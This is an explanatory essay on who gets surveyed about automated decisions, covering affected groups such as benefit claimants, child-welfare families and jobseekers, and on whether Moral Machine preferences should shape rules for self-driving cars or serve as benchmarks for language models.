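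All the claimants in these studies were members of Prolific, so they were comfortable enough online to earn money there. The studies also compared current claimants with everyone else, so a person whom a program had wrongly refused a benefit might count as a non-claimant, although few people are more affected by such a program.

### Families and child-welfare screening

Many child-welfare agencies in the United States use predictive risk models. The models draw on records such as earlier reports about a family, and sometimes criminal or benefits data, to estimate the risk to a child. Staff see the estimate when they decide whether and how to investigate.

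For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. The workshops took place in New Zealand and the United States, according to the project page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*. The researchers found that people were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system. If so, a more accurate model would do little to reassure them.

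In an example from Chouldechova's later slides, participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits, but wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. They saw it as a threat to tell a mother that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed. A survey that only had participants rate the tool would have recorded their opposition but not this reason for it.

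Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents who had been through the child-welfare system, and 20 worked for a child-welfare agency or had training in child social work, with some people in both groups. Most opposed the current predictive models because they thought the models made existing problems worse. Some wanted to use data instead to evaluate the agencies and their staff, or to advise people who must report suspected abuse on when not to report.

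These participants were more critical than Brown and colleagues' participants. This may be because Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model and asked about particular design choices, whereas Stapleton and colleagues worked independently and asked whether agencies should use such models at all. People who reject the whole idea may have little chance to say so when asked how to design it.

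Recruitment may also help explain the opposition. Stapleton and colleagues found 13 people through a contact at an organisation for affected parents, which also trained parent advocates. At least nine of the 14 parents were advocates, or trained or led advocates. Advocates know the system well and may speak about it more freely than other parents, but they may also be more critical of it. The workshops probably did not create the opposition, because surveys before and after them showed no significant change in people's views.

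### Communities likely to face discrimination

For *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Woodruff, Fox and colleagues spoke to people whom biased systems were likely to affect, whether or not those people knew of a decision about themselves. In the summer of 2016, 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area who were Black, Hispanic or on low incomes, recruited by a research firm, attended five-hour workshops in groups of 6 to 11. The researchers later interviewed 11 participants who had seemed especially engaged.

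The workshops used three scenarios:

- A newspaper's website showed a man advertisements for well-paid jobs and a woman advertisements for low-paid ones.
- A search engine suggested terms that stereotyped Black men and children as criminals.
- An app for finding restaurants left out businesses in areas with high crime rates.

Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but the scenarios angered many of them because they recognised the treatment. They compared it with being stopped by the police while driving or followed around a shop. One complained that websites chose what to show her by "basing it on what they think I am".

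Despite their experience of discrimination, participants mostly considered small percentage biases natural and impossible to fix, though researchers have argued that such biases can add up to serious disadvantage. If a regulator asked such a group how much bias to allow, its members might permit more harm than they would accept if they saw the accumulated effect.

Woodruff and colleagues point out that their choice of scenarios and their use of the term "algorithmic discrimination" may have influenced participants' answers. The workshops also took place at a Google site, and participants knew the company was involved, which may have softened their criticism of it.

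The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether wealthier or white Americans would have reacted differently. Woodruff and colleagues cite a larger survey by Plane and colleagues that allows a comparison. Almost half of its respondents considered it a moderate or severe problem for advertisers to use race to decide who sees a job advertisement, and Black respondents considered it more severe than others did.

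### Jobseekers

Public employment services in several countries use statistical profiling to estimate who is likely to remain unemployed. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) lists Australia, the Netherlands and the Belgian region of Flanders, where the scores help staff decide whom to contact first. Germany still relies on caseworkers' judgement, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Germans who were asked about an employment agency's program in the 2021 survey were therefore judging something that German jobseekers had not experienced.

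Research on private recruitment has included some jobseekers. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a short survey answered by 246 jobseekers on a recruitment agency's panel. The researchers interviewed nine of these jobseekers, as well as recruiters, other agency staff and companies.

Nine interviews can uncover a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, but they can also easily miss one. If one jobseeker in ten has a complaint, the chance that none of nine randomly chosen jobseekers has it is 0.9⁹, or 39%. With 44 people, as in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops, the chance falls to 1%. Neither sample was random, so the real chances may be higher or lower.

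Jobseekers who are recruited through the agency and hope it will find them work may also hesitate to criticise its software, even if the researchers promise to keep their answers confidential. People who gave up on the agency are less likely to be on its panel.

### Workers who take instructions from a program

Researchers can compare imagined and real experience of automated decisions most easily among workers. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) reviewed studies of both in *Toward human-centered AI management* and found that people who imagine an AI manager usually dislike the idea, while people who have one are often more positive.

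They argue that both kinds of study can mislead. People who imagine an AI manager may underestimate how well they would adapt, or rely on news stories about harsh warehouse conditions. Workers who already have an AI manager may praise it because they fear for their jobs, and those who hated it may have left. Workplace studies also seldom include a similar group with a human manager.

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, avoided the last problem by running an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the experiment involved 50 hourly paid workers who collected goods from shelves. For 15 days, a randomly chosen half received their lists of goods from a person, and the other half got theirs from a machine by scanning a barcode.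 An algorithm actually assigned the work in both groups, by the same rule, so only the apparent source differed.

Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer than those who got theirs from a person. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average worker in the machine group rated the process fairer than about five in six of the others did. The machine group also worked 15.6% to 17.9% faster. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results.

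This is strong evidence that people subject to a real system can prefer an algorithm, at least for simple tasks. But the preference may reflect workers' reaction to the person handing out the lists as much as their view of the algorithm. Workers had previously taken a printed list from a pile, so both arrangements were new, and a person who hands out work can seem to have favourites. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each group had only 25 workers.

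More than 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk who imagined being warehouse workers under the two arrangements also rated the algorithm as fairer. Their answers correctly predicted the direction of the effect, perhaps because the scenario described the task in detail instead of referring to "AI managers" in general.

For their own experiment, Dong and colleagues hired 504 people on Mechanical Turk to do real tasks under AI or human management. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, commitment or how fair they thought their treatment was, so the experiment found neither the dislike common in scenario studies nor the preference seen in the warehouse. An effect as large as the one in the warehouse would have been hard to miss in a sample of this size. But people who do small online tasks for strangers rarely have much contact with any manager.

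Researchers have also used simulated workplaces. Participants in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) made virtual tools while a manager's avatar watched, and rated how fair each evaluation was. According to the paper, people with an AI manager put up with lower pay without losing motivation. Participants experienced an evaluation instead of imagining one, but they did not risk losing a job they depended on.

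Results can change when an algorithm assigns work differently than managers do. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their cases from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. This result concerns output, and the analysts may still have considered the algorithm fair. But it shows why the warehouse results do not apply to every system that assigns work. Alibaba used the same assignment rule for both groups of workers, while the managers in Peru used their own discretion.

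### Professional knowledge and personal experience

A sample can seem closer to the affected population than it is. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited 150 law students and young legal professionals through Prolific. The participants judged imagined decisions by a car insurer, an airline choosing which passenger to move off an overbooked flight, and a lender with $50,000 to divide between two applicants.

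The legal group's answers differed from those of computer science students and recent graduates in earlier studies. The legal group thought it fairest to give each loan applicant $25,000, while the computer scientists preferred to divide the money in proportion to repayment rates. When asked who should be held accountable for an unfair hiring system, 76% of the legal group named the company using it, whereas the computer scientists had mostly named the team that built it. Training may explain these differences, though the groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, 66 of the 150 people in the legal group were South African.

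None of this makes the participants a sample of people subject to automated decisions. Every case they judged concerned somebody else, and only 28.7% of them currently worked in law. Almost half (46.7%) had some experience of court, but that figure includes observers and defence lawyers as well as people involved in a case. A lawyer may know how to challenge a loan refusal without ever having been refused a loan. To learn about people subject to automated decisions, Kleanthous and Kasinidou would have had to ask participants whether a program had ever decided something about them, and compare those who said yes with the rest.

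The term "decision subjects" can cause similar confusion. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, investigated what makes decisions seem fair to the people subject to them, but their 267 online participants read about a fictional loan process. Explanations and a right to contest the decision improved fairness ratings, while human oversight had no clear effect. These findings may well hold for real borrowers, but the participants had no loan at stake.

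### When the outcome colours the judgement

People tend to judge a process as fairer when it gives them what they want. Yurrita and colleagues call this outcome favourability bias. In a hypothetical example, 80% of the people a program approves for a benefit consider the program fair, compared with 30% of those it refuses.

| Whom the researchers ask | Consider the program fair |
|---|---|
| Current recipients | 80% |
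| Members of a group that helps people appeal | 30% |
| All applicants, if the program approves 70% | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65% |
| All applicants, if the program approves 40% | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50% |

All four figures come from affected people, and they can differ even if everyone answers honestly. A researcher who recruits through the benefits agency may report that the program is popular, while one who recruits through advocates finds the opposite. The last two rows show that the overall rating can also fall by 15 points just because the program approves fewer people, even if nobody changes their mind about how it works.

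Researchers can reduce the problem by recording each person's outcome and comparing people who received the same one. They can also ask applicants before the decision arrives, although applicants may then be especially anxious not to offend the agency.

### People who never find out

Only a few of Woodruff and colleagues' participants could recall an experience of algorithmic unfairness, but the researchers point out that others may have had one without realising it. A woman who sees only advertisements for low-paid jobs has no way of knowing what the website showed men. A jobseeker in Flanders whose caseworker calls late may not know that a low risk score was the reason.

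A survey that asks "Has a computer program ever made a decision about you?" will therefore count many affected people as unaffected. If their views resemble those of people who know they were affected, this mistake makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 40% of affected people and 60% of others accept a system, and that a quarter of the survey's "unaffected" group were affected without knowing it. Acceptance in that group will be 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55%, so the measured gap will be 15 points instead of 20.

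The organisation that runs the system can often identify the people its decisions affect from its records. Researchers who use those records need the organisation's cooperation, and people may then be afraid to criticise the system in case they lose a job or a benefit.

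## From survey answers to rules for machines

Even a flawless survey would not settle what a machine should do. Suppose every adult in a country answered carefully, with the option to treat young and old equally, and 75% wanted self-driving cars to spare the young before the old. A regulator would still have to decide whether to write that preference into law. Researchers disagree about how much weight the preference would deserve. Some have already turned people's answers to the Moral Machine into a decision rule for cars, and others use the answers to score language models.

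### Whether public preferences should count

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) explains that Awad and colleagues had a practical reason for consulting the public. They assumed that ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they differed too much from what ordinary people think. The Moral Machine did not test this prediction about behaviour. Visitors chose whom a car should spare, but were not asked which rules they would refuse to accept. Someone who prefers cars to spare children may still be willing to cross the road in front of one that ignores age.

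Harris (2020), in *The Immoral Machine*, rejects the whole project. He interprets it as an argument in four steps:

1. Researchers find out what the public prefers.
2. They claim popular acceptance for these preferences and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. They treat the public's agreement as a moral licence.
4. The licence becomes permission to program cars to sacrifice people outside them to save those inside.

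This is unfair to Awad and colleagues, who warned policymakers not to treat their data as decisive. The fourth step also doesn't fit the results well, because visitors slightly preferred sparing pedestrians to sparing passengers.

Harris's other objections are harder to answer. He argues that majorities can be wrong, and compares the survey to deciding whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would prefer. He thinks public morality develops slowly out of history, art and experience, so quick answers on a website do not reveal it. He also argues that democracies need a careful legal process before they impose death on innocent people who have not consented. One of his examples is an English case in which judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one.

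Paulo and colleagues defend a limited use of surveys. They reply that laws can change, and that public preferences may properly influence the change as long as the result respects constitutional rights. Majorities can be wrong, but so can philosophers, whose judgements also shift with the order and wording of the cases. They also object to Harris's use of an 1884 case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a legislator decides in advance how a whole class of accidents should end.

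The flat-earth comparison is a good objection to the view that a poll can establish what is right, but not to Awad and colleagues' claim about acceptance, which is a claim about people's attitudes. Harris's point about consent is stronger, because a pedestrian killed under a rule that 75% of respondents supported has not agreed to it. The same is true of a rule written by experts, but legislation at least lets the pedestrian vote beforehand and challenge the rule in court.

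Paulo and colleagues accept that some majority preferences should not count. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly, the result may show little more than who is in the majority. Regulators need a way to dismiss such preferences, but Paulo and colleagues do not offer one.

### Weighing preferences against ethical theories

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a method in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. It adapts reflective equilibrium, an approach associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Savulescu and colleagues replace the single person's judgements with the public's:

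1. Researchers screen the survey data. They discard answers that depend on wording or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and where possible correct what people say by what they do.
2. Policymakers compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains weight with each serious theory that supports it.
3. Citizens' juries, and then policymakers and experts, deliberate about the results and propose a policy, which still has to go through the democratic process.

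They apply the method to the Moral Machine using three theories. On a strict Kantian view, everyone has equal dignity and nobody may be traded off against others. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the accident. Suppose one path kills five people and the other kills one. A person equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the car saves the five, but only a 1/2 chance if it tosses a coin.

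| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare more people | no | yes | yes | strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young | no | yes | probably, if the age gap is large | needs more deliberation |
| Spare women | no | no | no | dismissed, however popular |

The method explains why a regulator may ignore a majority that favours saving women but should take seriously a majority that favours saving more lives. It is less helpful when theories disagree, as they do about age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready formula for such cases. They suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

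Their screening is also too lenient. They accept the Moral Machine's results as genuine global preferences, partly because the dataset's "massive size" eases their concern about volunteers, but having more volunteers does not correct for self-selection. They are also reassured that people who read descriptions answered like people who saw only pictures, but neither group could choose equal treatment. By their own standard, they should at least have treated the preference for the young as uncertain.

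Using behaviour to correct stated preferences is also harder than they suggest. They cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice some to save more when the choice was realistic. But in the experiment with orphans' meals people were less willing, so a regulator would not know which way to correct a survey about cars.

One alternative is to let each owner choose the car's settings. Savulescu and colleagues reject this because most people approve of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save others, but would rather buy one that protects them and their families. Another alternative is a referendum, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, object that referendums often give coarse results that leave out voters' reasons. A ballot on whether cars may consider age, for example, would not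 show whether supporters were thinking of toddlers or 40-year-olds.

According to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026), Savulescu now co-leads a national research programme in Singapore that is named after the method and covers AI among other subjects.

### What German law requires

In 2017, before the Moral Machine results were published, an expert ethics commission of Germany's federal transport ministry prohibited "any distinction based on personal features" in unavoidable accidents, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Savulescu and colleagues note that the commission forbade cars to change course and sacrifice people who were not involved, rather than concluding that cars should give everyone an equal chance.

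The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 wrote the ban on weighing people's personal features into law. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must avoid and reduce damage and give the highest priority to human life. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The table compares these requirements with the Moral Machine's average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which Paulo and colleagues list.

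| Moral Machine preference | AMCE | German act |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | required |
| More people over fewer | 0.51 | no explicit rule |
| Young over old | 0.49 | prohibited |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | no explicit rule |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | prohibited, if status is a personal characteristic |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | prohibited |
| Women over men | 0.12 | prohibited |
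| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | no explicit rule |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | no explicit rule |

A legislator who wanted only to follow public opinion could find survey support both for and against the German act's rule on age, where the act appears to defy that opinion most clearly. When researchers offered people the option of treating young and old alike, 77% chose it in Bigman and Gray's first study and 61% in their second, but only 41% did in the later experiment by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman.

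The act is less clear about whether cars should minimise the number of people hit. A duty to reduce damage may favour hitting one person instead of three, but the summary includes no explicit rule on this. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Survey evidence could be more useful here because responses to this question depend less on the answer options. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 60% still wanted cars to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. The figure was 81.6% in the second study, which used revised wording.

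### Informing a decision without making it

Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, says they never meant to use polls to decide what cars should do. Paulo and colleagues report that he sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but thinks it unfortunate that Germany's citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

This answers the charge that polls would replace moral judgement, but inaccurate polls can still mislead policymakers who are free to ignore them. A minister may hear that three-quarters of people want cars to spare the young without knowing that the figure is a share of decisions, not of people, and that it comes from volunteers' forced choices.

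The reply also depends on a legislature deciding whether survey answers become rules for machines. Parliamentary debate, constitutional rights and elections can all stop a popular but unjust preference from becoming law, but an engineer who trains a system on survey answers can bypass all three.

### A voting system built from Moral Machine answers

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a proof-of-concept system for making ethical decisions by voting. Their co-authors included Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan from the Moral Machine team, who had realised that its data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". This is in tension with Awad and Dsouza's later assurance that the team never proposed to train real cars on the data. But the system would act only as a last resort, when no technical way of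 avoiding an accident remained and the law gave no answer.

It works in four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each.
2. **Learn each visitor's weights.** They described every outcome by 23 features: the number of each of the 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each visitor, they estimated the 23 weights that best explained that person's choices.
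3. **Average the weights.** This gives one set of weights for everybody, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million separate models.
4. **Decide.** The car multiplies each feature of an outcome by its average weight, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest score.

In the second step, the model allows for some randomness in people's choices:

chance that a visitor prefers A to B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

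Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability using the normal curve. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84%, and a deficit of 2 gives 2%.

The car never counts votes, although the researchers call this voting. They proved that, with a single set of weights, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under all the common voting rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later showed that many rules are efficient in models of this kind. The choice of voting rule therefore matters less than the averaging before it.

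Averaging survey answers can overturn the majority's preference. In an invented example, five visitors compare outcome A, which spares a child, with outcome B, which spares an adult.

| Visitors | Score of A − score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Three | +1 | 84% |
| Two | −2 | 2% |
| Average of all five | −0.2 | 51% |

Three of the five models favour A, so A would narrowly win a vote among them. But the average score is negative, so the car picks B. Such reversals were rare in the real data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights gave the same answer as a vote among the visitors' models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

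The 98.2% figure measures only how well the shortcut reproduces a vote among models. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen, so the researchers could not check the system's choices against theirs. The individual models were probably poor, since each had 23 weights estimated from about 14 answers. In simulations with 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging over so many people to cancel much of the noise. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but averaging does not remove an error that most visitors share.

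The makeup of the sample directly affects the system's choices. The researchers gave every visitor equal weight and did not adjust the result to match any population, so a country with ten times as many visitors had ten times the influence. When they write that the car chooses what society considers least catastrophic, they treat the voters as representing society.

The forced choice affects the model less directly. A visitor who ignored sex would tend to get similar weights for men and women, so the model can represent indifference. But it has no way to represent someone who uses age to break a tie when forced to choose and still objects to any car that considers age.

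Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether a car should consider gender and profession at all. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics would rule out the system as built, because the 20 character types distinguish people by age, sex and fitness. An engineer could merge the types into a single count of people, but that would discard many of the preferences the survey set out to measure.

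### Smaller electorates and narrower decisions

Some of the same researchers later applied the approach to food donations. Working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, they asked a few dozen people which organisations should receive incoming food. The participants were representatives of donor and recipient organisations, volunteers who deliver the food, and the charity's staff. Many made up to 100 comparisons each, and models of their choices then predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

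Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, these voters knew the subject, and many were affected by the results. But the list does not include the people who eat the food. A food pantry's manager may want large, regular deliveries, while its clients may care more about what is in them.

Another safeguard is to limit what the preferences can decide. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system by Freedman and colleagues for matching kidney donors with patients, which weighted eight types of patient using the answers of 289 Mechanical Turk workers. The system used these weights only to choose between plans that already matched the greatest possible number of patients, so a biased sample could affect who received a kidney but not how many people did.

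Noothigattu and colleagues also criticise how that system calculated its weights. If people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the system gives the young patient nine times the weight (0.9 ÷ 0.1). But 90% may only mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers the young patient.

### Scoring language models against the volunteers

Researchers have also made the Moral Machine's results a standard for language models. In an early large test, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave written versions of the dilemmas to 52 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" in between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios. The researchers calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured how far they were from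 the human ones:

distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences between the model's AMCE and the human AMCE)

Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to the human results. Updates did not always bring models closer. From Claude 3 to 3.5, the Sonnet model moved closer to the human results, but the smaller Haiku model moved further away. Many models also showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly. For example, GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans over pets and more people over fewer were both above 0.9.

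A short distance means that a model resembles the volunteers, which is different from being ethical or lawful. Suppose a model ignores age, status, fitness and sex, as German law seems to require, and matches the volunteers exactly on the other five factors. Its distance is:

√(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.63

A model that discriminates on all four exactly as the volunteers did has a distance of zero. Another model might match the volunteers except that it always spares humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Its distance is √(0.42² + 0.49²) = 0.65, almost the same as that of the model that does not discriminate, although few people would consider the two equally flawed.

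The score also compares a single model with the average of millions of people. A visitor who always spares the young has an AMCE of 1 for age, and one who ignores age has an AMCE of 0. Both are about 0.5 from the human average of 0.49, so both would lose marks for being unlike a human. To match the average, a model has to spare the young in about three-quarters of dilemmas, and perhaps very few visitors do that.

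Any bias in the sample carries over to the score. If the volunteers favour the young more than other people do, models score higher for doing the same. The choice was also forced, so neither the visitors nor the models could choose equal treatment. A model and a person may therefore agree under this format but disagree once a third option is available.

Later work has changed the dilemmas more than the answer format. In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 models and Mistral-Large 13,122 scenarios in which a car endangers either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. Everyone in a group had the same risk of dying, from 20% to 80%. Such risks are more realistic than certain death, and they separate the size of a group from the expected number of deaths. For example, six passengers with a 20% risk have fewer expected deaths (1.2) than two pedestrians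 with an 80% risk (1.6). Age, gender and the expected number of deaths all influenced GPT-4's choices.

Xu and colleagues first revised their instructions over five rounds, with a language model's help, until the answers became stable. Stable answers are easier to analyse, but revising the instructions this way may hide how much a model's choices depend on the wording.

Researchers were still using the volunteers' answers as a standard in 2026. Ng and Kasneci, for example, used the country-level results to audit robots controlled by language models. Researchers could learn more from such tests by letting models choose equal treatment and comparing the models' answers with those of people who had the same option, such as Bigman and Gray's participants.
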